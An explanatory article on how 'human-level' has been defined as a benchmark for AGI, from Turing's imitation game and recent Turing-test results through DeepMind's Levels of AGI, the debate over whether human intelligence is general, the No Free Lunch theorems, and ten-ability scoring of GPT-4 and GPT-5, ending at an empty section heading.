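# Human Intelligence as a Benchmark for Artificial General Intelligence

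## What "human-level" has meant in artificial intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad rather than narrow ability. Definitions differ, but under most of them a machine counts as AGI once it matches humans across most cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that need no body. Humans are the natural benchmark because, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) points out, they are the only existing example of general intelligence. Many forecasters also expect AI progress to speed up sharply once machines reach "human level".

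Researchers have meant several different things by "human level" since 1950. Whether human ability is a good measure of general intelligence, and whether a machine reaching it would imply anything about how fast AI will improve afterward, are open questions whose answers largely depend on which meaning is used.

### Some terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as 500 mathematics problems with known answers. A score means little without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. If 200 adults take the test and average 80%, the baseline is 80%. The baseline depends on which adults take the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine.

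Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn, and performance is how well it does any one of them. IBM's Deep Blue had very high performance and almost no generality. It beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could not readily apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming, as Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) note in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*.

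People often use "human-level" and "human-like" interchangeably. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish a human-like system, which thinks by processes comparable to people's, from a human-level system, which thinks as well as people do by any means. Neither implies the other. A pocket calculator adds far better than a person but doesn't work the way a person does. A program that copied a schoolchild's long division, including the mistakes, would be human-like but of little use.

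### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator simply has to tell a human from a machine. The messages are typed so that voice and appearance don't influence the interrogator, because the game is meant to compare only intellectual capacities.

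Turing recognized from the start that a machine might think in a very different way from a person and so fail to pass for one. A man pretending to be a machine would also fail, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the imitation game well. His reply implies that passing is some evidence of thinking, but that failing shows little. Imitating human faults also helps a machine pass. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in his sample dialogue the answerer pauses for thirty seconds and then gets an addition wrong by a hundred.

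Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning.

It took nearer seventy-five. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and as human witness. Each interrogator chatted with one person and one AI side by side for up to five minutes and then picked the human. Over 1,023 games the results came out like this:

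| AI witness | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta), with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages and knows little about the world. With it, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than the real people it was compared with. The study included ELIZA as a check, because ELIZA would also have scored about 50% if interrogators had been guessing at random.

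Turing's own threshold is lower than even odds. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 without the persona still picked the right witness only 64% of the time, which is inside his 70%. (Undergraduates taken alone managed about 72%, just outside it.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether a machine can pass the Turing test from the conceptual question of whether a machine that passed would deserve credit for thought or intelligence. Jones and Bergen settled the empirical question for five-minute chats with lay judges, but they call the test a measure of how human a system seems, not a direct test of intelligence. Their game records support this view. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and ignorance was among the better clues that a witness was human. The result barely made the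 news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025).

### From chess to jobs

Other researchers looked for a single accomplishment hard enough to stand for the whole of intelligence, and for a while many favoured chess. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects some of these hopes. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Newell's group cautioned that there might be a trick, an effective method as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, though they saw none in sight. Deep Blue roughly fit that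 description, since it played chess above human level but not in a human-like way, and it was of no use for anything else.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early leaders, suggested replacing the Turing test with a broad "employment test", which the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. AI programs would pass if they could perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. Nilsson's examples, taken from an American list of job classifications, include receptionist, computer programmer, paralegal, and marriage and family counselor. They also include dishwasher and roofer's helper, so his test covers physical work, unlike most later definitions of AGI. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied by asking what they thought human-level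 AI meant, given that humans do all of them.

As MIRI notes, Nilsson later in the same article asked only for the capability to automate a job, partly because many jobs disappear for other reasons. MIRI also calls the test a bit "unfair", since probably no single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations. Nilsson's test changes the standard from matching one person in conversation, as Turing proposed, to matching a workforce.

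*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a recent variant that brings back disguise, the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An agent passes the test for a given job if an employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would declare "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

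### The term AGI and the companies' definitions

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than Nilsson's test. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The comparison with the brain suggests human-like intelligence, while the rest of the definition suggests human-level intelligence. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg coined the same term independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book's definition does not mention people. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created. Among computer scientists,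 Legg and Goertzel popularized a definition that does use people as the standard, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

OpenAI's 2018 charter moved the comparison back to work, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this wording, matching people is no longer enough and the system must act largely on its own, but it may still fail at many jobs. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) approve of economic value as something that can be measured. They object that some tasks which need intelligence have no clear price, and that legal or social barriers might prevent a system capable of valuable work from realising any of that value.

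The wording of AGI definitions has mattered financially. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended in part on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and under terms the two companies agreed in October 2025, an expert panel would have to verify any claim that it had, Scientific American reported. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents with a much blunter criterion, $100 billion in profits, which does not measure any particular ability. They also complain that company definitions do not specify whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, an average person, or one picked at random.

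Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to be more exact about what "human-level" means. Their paper "Levels of AGI" grades AI performance by human percentile and treats generality as a separate dimension.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
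| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so only people literate and fluent in English count when the task is writing English. A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on a few. The standard compares its performance with that of humans but doesn't require it to work like a human mind. Physical tasks are optional, but the system must be able to learn new skills. Autonomy is rated on a separate scale, and a system only has to show that it could do the work, even if nobody deploys it.

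According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticize the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* for having only two grades of generality, narrow and general, and propose five instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, says the levels make it harder to shift the criteria for AGI. However, it argues that the scheme doesn't fully specify how percentiles correspond to levels and has no set procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks. Later efforts have tried to measure the comparison with humans more precisely. Some use scored batteries of psychological tests, and others use time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

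### Doing or learning, and how much

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks it must cover.

Employers distinguish between what a new hire can already do and what they can learn. An accountant who has never used the firm's software would fail a test on it on Monday, but would show an ability to learn by mastering it within the week. A program trained on a million finished tax returns might do excellent work on its first day but fail to adapt when the tax law changes.

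Definitions of intelligence also differ in the range of tasks they cover. In one of the widest, Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They counted every computable environment, including those where people would do very badly. Narrower definitions cover only what people can do, or only the work people do for pay.

| Scope | The system must do the tasks | The system must be able to learn them |
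|---|---|---|
| Everything | Legg and Hutter's definition (2007) | The definition in Goertzel's book |
| What people can do | Legg and Goertzel's popular wording; Levels of AGI | Murray Shanahan's definition (2015): able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human |
| Paid work | OpenAI's charter; Nilsson's employment test | Nilsson's research programme |

Some of these placements are rough. "Levels of AGI" is mainly about what systems can do, but its list of tasks includes learning. Nilsson appears twice because his test measures the jobs a system can do, but he recommended building "educable systems" and teaching them those jobs. His recommendation is in the abstract that Adams and colleagues reprint.

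Goldfeder and colleagues prefer learning because, they argue, it has an obvious measure, how quickly a system adapts to a new task, whereas a test of doing needs an ever longer list of tasks. They also deny that human intelligence is general, which is a separate dispute.

A system can meet one definition of human-level and fail another. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in March 2025. The following month, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel listed it at Level 1 of the DeepMind scale, "Emerging", where general systems perform about as well as unskilled humans. Morris and colleagues had matched the OpenAI charter's threshold to Level 4, so GPT-4.5 was three levels short of that standard. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality is what matters and that the language models of that year already were AGI, so on their view GPT-4.5 qualifies too. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures,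 is at Level 5 among narrow systems but could not take the Turing test.

The choice of definition also affects how fast we should expect progress to be after a system meets it. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change", and that the ability to learn new skills might speed up progress. There is little reason to expect such effects from a model that can pass for a laconic teenager for five minutes. They are more plausible from a system that meets a paid-work standard, provided it can do the jobs of the people who build AI.

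## Is human intelligence general?

Most definitions of AGI treat people as the standard example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, disagrees. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that calling this "general" intelligence wrongly assumes that human intelligence is general.

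### The argument that people are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general because natural selection honed people for the skills they needed to survive in the physical world. This is why walking comes easily to us and chess doesn't, although chess is much easier for a computer. Outside those skills, we often do badly. Most educated adults can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven, and some animals have abilities that no person has, such as echolocation.

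Human intelligence feels general to people, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, because they can't perceive their own blind spots. LeCun made the same point on a podcast in December 2025, saying that we are general across the problems we can imagine, but that there are many we can't imagine (Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*).

Some people call humans general because an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, think abstractly and do much else. Others call humanity as a whole general because it can produce a specialist for "any" task, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that both definitions are circular, because they test humans only on tasks chosen from those humans can do. They conclude that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way", and that people instead have a remarkable ability to adapt within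 the range of tasks they evolved to address.

These premises are mostly true, but they don't establish how narrow people are. Evolution may have tuned us for survival partly by giving us a broad ability to learn, which would explain why people can do calculus even though it didn't help their ancestors survive. The blind-spot premise explains why we would feel general even if we weren't, but it doesn't show that we aren't. We can also see many of our limits, since Goldfeder and colleagues list plenty of things that people do badly. The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who calls humans general without comparing them with something else.

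### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He is the best that human adaptation to chess has produced, yet ordinary computers play much better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very difficult. LeCun likes to point out that a $30 gadget can beat you at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because humans in general are bad at it and he is much less bad than the rest.

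LeCun's explanation is that playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people have neither the speed nor the memory for it. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes this explanation from the podcast.

All of this is about performance, and a limit on how well people can do one task is weak evidence about how general their intelligence is. A student who reaches a fair standard in thirty subjects is more general than one who wins a national prize in one subject but can't do any of the others. According to Sullivan, critics of LeCun similarly argue that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with "machine savants" like calculators.

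Saying that someone "can" do a task requires a passing mark. People would be narrow if they fell below any reasonable mark on most tasks, but the chess example doesn't show that they do. Carlsen plays legal, purposeful and very strong chess, and fails only if the mark is the level of the best machine. By that mark, a system would have to be the best at everything to count as general, and there would be no distinction between breadth and performance.

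Chess is also a problem for the evolutionary premise. The brain didn't evolve to play chess, so Carlsen's ability is some evidence of how far human learning extends beyond what the brain evolved to do. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that people don't reach a high level at such tasks, which is true if "high" means as good as a computer.

### Tasks that no person could learn

A stronger case would involve tasks that people can't learn at all. LeCun described one as a thought experiment in a 2019 interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Someone cuts the nerve and installs a device that scrambles the fibers, always in the same way. No information is lost, but signals from neighboring points in the world now reach cells that are far apart in the visual cortex and have no connections with one another. LeCun is sure that a person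 would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy.

He then adds a counting argument. If each fiber is either on or off, the eye sends the brain a pattern of a million bits. There are 2^n possible patterns of n bits, and so 2^(2^n) possible rules for sorting them into "yes" and "no". That makes 256 rules for three bits and about 10^308 for ten. For a million bits, the visual cortex can compute only a "tiny sliver" of the possible rules.

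The scrambled nerve illustrates well how much human vision depends on built-in wiring, but it tests the visual cortex more than the whole person. A scientist with a recording of the million signals could work out which fibers used to be neighbors by checking which ones tend to fire together. The counting argument, if it worked, would rule out general intelligence in any computer as well as in humans. Storing an arbitrary rule of this kind would take 2^1,000,000 bits of memory, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so every computer that anyone could ever build is also limited to a tiny fraction of such rules.

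The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used unlearnable tasks to argue, in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), that researchers were wrong to use "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. A later version, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), opens with a hypothetical company that announces a human-level AI. The system fails when asked to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize a phone number, and its makers explain that most people can't do those things either.

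Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Some narrow AI systems have learned to tell from a photograph of the retina whether a person smokes, to reconstruct passwords from the sound of typing, or to estimate a face from a voice. Yampolskiy holds that no unaided person could learn these skills efficiently. If so, humans aren't general by his definition, and an AI that only matched humans wouldn't be AGI.

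The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition is extremely demanding. If another agent can learn even one skill that a system can't, that system isn't general. No existing system comes close to meeting this standard. Yampolskiy allows that humans, dolphins and mice are each general within a limited set of domains, which is closer to what most people mean by "general".

The definition also leads Yampolskiy to equate AGI with superintelligence, since a system that can learn everything learnable already exceeds people. He infers that the definition settles the debate over "takeoff speed", or how quickly AI would go from AGI to superintelligence, in favor of a fast takeoff. But there would still be an interval between human-level AI and Yampolskiy's AGI, and we can't work out from a definition whether it would last a week or a century.

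Yampolskiy quotes a better example than chess from the AI researcher François Chollet. In the traveling salesperson problem, people look for the shortest route through a set of points. When experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did much worse, scoring below a very simple method that always goes next to the farthest point. The task had hardly changed, so this suggests that people's skill depends on something specific to looking for short routes. Chollet's other examples include reasoning in four dimensions and multiplying ten-digit numbers. Chollet himself concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree, and that humans are general "only in a limited sense".

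### Hassabis's reply

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means doing well in every computable environment. General intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, requires an architecture that can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains qualify because they and today's large AI models "are approximate Turing Machines" (quoted in The Decoder).

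A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, following a finite table of rules. This simple device can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a computer can. A system is Turing complete if it can do whatever any Turing machine can do. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the rules by hand, and so is Turing complete in principle. Hassabis says "approximate" because real memory is limited. The LessWrong post *Paradigms for computation* points out that even an ordinary computer isn't formally Turing complete, because it can't expand its memory without limit.

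This shows less than it may seem to. Suppose a clerk has a printout of a chess program that examines a million positions per second. At one position a minute, day and night, the clerk would need nearly two years to reproduce one second of the program's computation. With a few centuries and enough paper, the clerk could beat Carlsen without knowing the rules of chess. But the clerk would not have learned to play, because he would only be carrying out a procedure that someone else found.

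Hassabis would say that a clerk could also carry out a learning procedure, and this is correct. But so could the processor in LeCun's $30 gadget, given enough extra memory and the right software. Approximate Turing completeness therefore can't be what makes a person more general than a chess computer. The interesting question is what a system will learn from ordinary experience, without being given the program.

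Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing complete, but their main reply is that Turing completeness would not matter. They argue that a system should be judged by how it performs with finite memory, time and attention, and that under these limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

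They are right that limits matter, because an ability that would take centuries to use is not much of an ability. But generality then depends on how much a system can learn with the time and data it has, and people do rather well by that measure. Hassabis made this point too, writing that it is amazing that humans could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

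### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. These theorems prove that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

The proof is mostly counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which a learner has to guess a rule that assigns one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs, numbered from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict what 0 goes to.

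Most people would say 0, but 19^16 rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and they are divided evenly among the 19 possible answers. One of them, the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, gives 9 when x is 0. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right for one nineteenth of the rules that fit, which is no better than chance. The same is true for any observations and any way of learning from them. To beat chance, a learner has to favor some rules over others before it sees any data, a preference called its inductive bias.

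In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun takes the theorems to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently and that a completely general intelligence is therefore impossible. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise argues that any claim of general learning presupposes some structured set of tasks. Hassabis agrees that, in practice, a finite system has to specialize to some degree.

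The theorems leave open how broad a useful bias can be. They cover every possible problem, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that the vast majority of these problems are pure noise. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits. Real data usually compress far more because they contain regularities, some of which are common to very different kinds of data.

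To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data with no spatial structure, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, and did well enough for the team to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new data. A bias that suits photographs therefore also helped with data such as airline delays. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows in theory that some algorithms with a bias toward structure do very well on all structured classification problems, although no computer could run them exactly. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this to intelligence, arguing that it only has to work in worlds with regularities.

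Wolpert never meant to suggest that real problems are a uniform sample of all possible ones. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he warns that pointing out that they aren't does not tell us which algorithm suits them. We could try several algorithms and keep whichever best predicts held-out data, but that procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorem covers it too. Averaged over all problems, we would do equally well by keeping the worst. For the same reason, Yampolskiy is wrong to suggest that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them.

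So a bias has to come from somewhere. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) replies that if a bias needs justification, so does the assumption that all problems are equally likely. It quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who thinks that anyone who makes this assumption is already certain that the world is irregular.

Evolution can't create a bias from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule and die when it gives the wrong answer. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Real organisms had a better start because simple mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones, which favors simple rules. Evolution did give people a bias, but a preference for simple regularities is broad enough to be useful for physics as well as for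 finding food.

Goldfeder and colleagues also offer an informal version of the No Free Lunch theorem, in which a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a separate argument, because the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that tasks have little in common, but learning to read, which takes a child years, helps with nearly everything the child learns afterward.

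The theorems rule out a learner that beats chance on every conceivable problem. Because they apply equally to people, chess programs and any future AI, they can't show that people are narrower than anything else.

### Three claims about human generality

Much of the dispute comes from running together three claims.

One reading of the claim that human intelligence is general is that people can do everything. Nobody in this debate believes that, yet the examples of echolocation, Beethoven's symphonies and Magnus Carlsen's chess rating are mainly evidence against it.

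Another claim is that people can learn everything. Hassabis comes closest to saying this, but he assumes unlimited time, memory and data. The claim is false of actual people, who have only decades to learn and can hold only a few things in mind at once.

The remaining claim, that people can learn far more than any other known system, holds up with two qualifications. First, it is about what a person could learn. Nobody has time to become a surgeon, a plumber and a concert pianist, and much of humanity's breadth comes from dividing the work. Second, the claim is much safer when people are compared with animals, or with programs like Deep Blue, than with the latest AI. Large models now cover more subjects and languages than any one person knows, so whether people still learn more depends on which tasks we count, and on whether we count what a model learned in training or only what it can pick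 up afterward. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept something close to the claim when they write that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

A human benchmark would arguably still be useful if AI had overtaken people in breadth, provided that people can do a wide range of tasks, that we care about those tasks, and that we can measure how well people do them. But we can't treat "human-level" as the top of the scale, because matching people on every cognitive task they can do wouldn't show whether a machine can do the tasks they can't.

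Goldfeder and colleagues would still object to the word "general", because they think it encourages researchers to try to build imitations of people. But most of the definitions they criticize require only human-level performance, by whatever means. Their own proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, requires a system to become better than humans at anything humans can do, so it also sets human performance as a minimum.

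The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that human intelligence is worth aiming for. He considers "general intelligence" a meaningless concept, because a strategy is only intelligent relative to some goal and environment, and he sees no more reason to reproduce the human mind in a machine than the human body. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the best self-driving car would also make a good babysitter. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to do each task worse than a specialist.

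For many products this is probably right, although the history of machine learning is mixed. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, but Goldblum and colleagues note that in language and vision, a few general designs have replaced many specialized ones. The claim is less convincing for jobs that combine many skills. An AI researcher reads papers, writes code, designs experiments and decides which results to believe, and a tool that does only one of these leaves the rest to a person. If we want to know when AI could do that whole job, we should compare it with the human range of skills, even if that range is a small part of everything a mind could do.

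## Tests of general intelligence built on human psychology

To compare a machine with the human range of skills, we need a list of those skills and a way to score them. Psychologists have worked on both for more than a century, and their tests are one practical reason for using people as the standard. Another is that people designed most of the world's tasks for other people. Contracts, spreadsheets and road signs are made for readers with roughly human eyesight, memory and background knowledge, so a machine that lacks one of these will probably fail at some tasks, however well it does at others. A third reason is that nobody has a better example of general intelligence, although LeCun and others deny that human intelligence is general.

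Kanaya and Magine (2024) point out in *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* that human test scores also come with an interpretation. An IQ score compares someone with a large sample of other people, and it helps determine who enters a gifted program or is diagnosed with an intellectual disability. AI engineers have more often reported a single accuracy figure, which can hide which mistakes a system makes.

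### Factor analysis and Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could explain a pattern of correlations. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, reading, mental rotation and jigsaw puzzles. Vocabulary correlates with reading at 0.7, rotation correlates with jigsaws at 0.7, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. An analyst would infer a verbal factor and a spatial factor, plus a weaker general factor that explains why the verbal and spatial tests correlate at all. A test's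 loading is the strength of its relation to a factor. In real human data, the general factor, known as *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges the results of a century of such analyses in three layers. The top layer is *g*, the second contains about 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visual processing and short-term memory, and the third contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

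### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, was the first prominent attempt to turn CHC theory into a measure of AGI. It requires an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The comparison is with one person, not the combined expertise of all college-educated people. This standard is still demanding, because a score of 100% requires mastery of every ability on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee.

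The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues split each ability into narrower ones worth a few points each, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
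| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a set of flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
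| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 received full marks for deduction (2 points), understanding what other people believe (2) and planning (1). It got 2 of the 4 points for induction, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples, and none for adaptation, which was worth 1 point. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures adaptation in people by having them sort cards by an unstated rule, which they must work out from being told "right" or "wrong".

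These scores come from human graders rather than a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and a grader decides whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder to inflate a score by training a model on the questions, and they advise graders to reword questions for the same reason. However, two graders can give the same model different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and suggest that readers judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable.

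The project page for *A Definition of AGI* still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score describes a model from 2025, not the state of AI in late 2026. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. In two years the models went from 4 to 10 points in mathematics and from 0 to 7 in reasoning, while memory storage stayed at 0.

Users could partly make up for that zero by putting everything relevant into GPT-5's prompt, much as someone with amnesia might carry a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading everything each time takes a lot of computation and fails once a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Using a search engine similarly compensates for a model's tendency to invent facts. People use notebooks and search engines too, so it seems right to count a successful workaround as an ability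 if the score is meant to measure performance. That argument is less convincing if the score is meant to show which underlying abilities a system has.

### Adding up ten abilities

GPT-5's overall result depends on how its ten scores are combined. The scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. They add up to 57, so their ordinary average is 5.7 out of 10, which puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI. Their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0 because the memory-storage score is 0. Their minimum is also 0, so by either of these measures GPT-5 has made no progress toward AGI.

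With an ordinary average, a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and a zero in memory storage would get 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would still be functionally impaired. They recommend publishing the profile of scores along with the total, and say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. The starting point is a family of averages called generalized means:

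M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s's are a system's scores on n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity it gives the minimum. Fourati computes the mean for every p between −1 and 1 and takes the average of the results. A perfectly even profile keeps its ordinary score under this procedure, while an uneven one loses points. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati works from a total one point higher than the 57% above.)

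The idea is sensible, but the measure is unstable when a score is zero. For every p at or below 0, a single zero makes the mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score, so GPT-5's geometric mean in the paper is 16% instead of 0. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage, an improvement too small for any user to notice, its geometric mean would have been about 39% and its coherence score would have risen by half, to about 36%.

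Fourati also observes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of adult ability are not on the same scale.

How much a missing ability matters depends on the task, so no formula can settle it. People with severe amnesia can often still talk, reason and do arithmetic, and it would be odd to score their general intelligence as zero. But few employers would give them a job that requires remembering last week's decisions. Similarly, a lack of lasting memory hardly affects a model on a request it can finish in five minutes, but may rule it out for a project that takes months.

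### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

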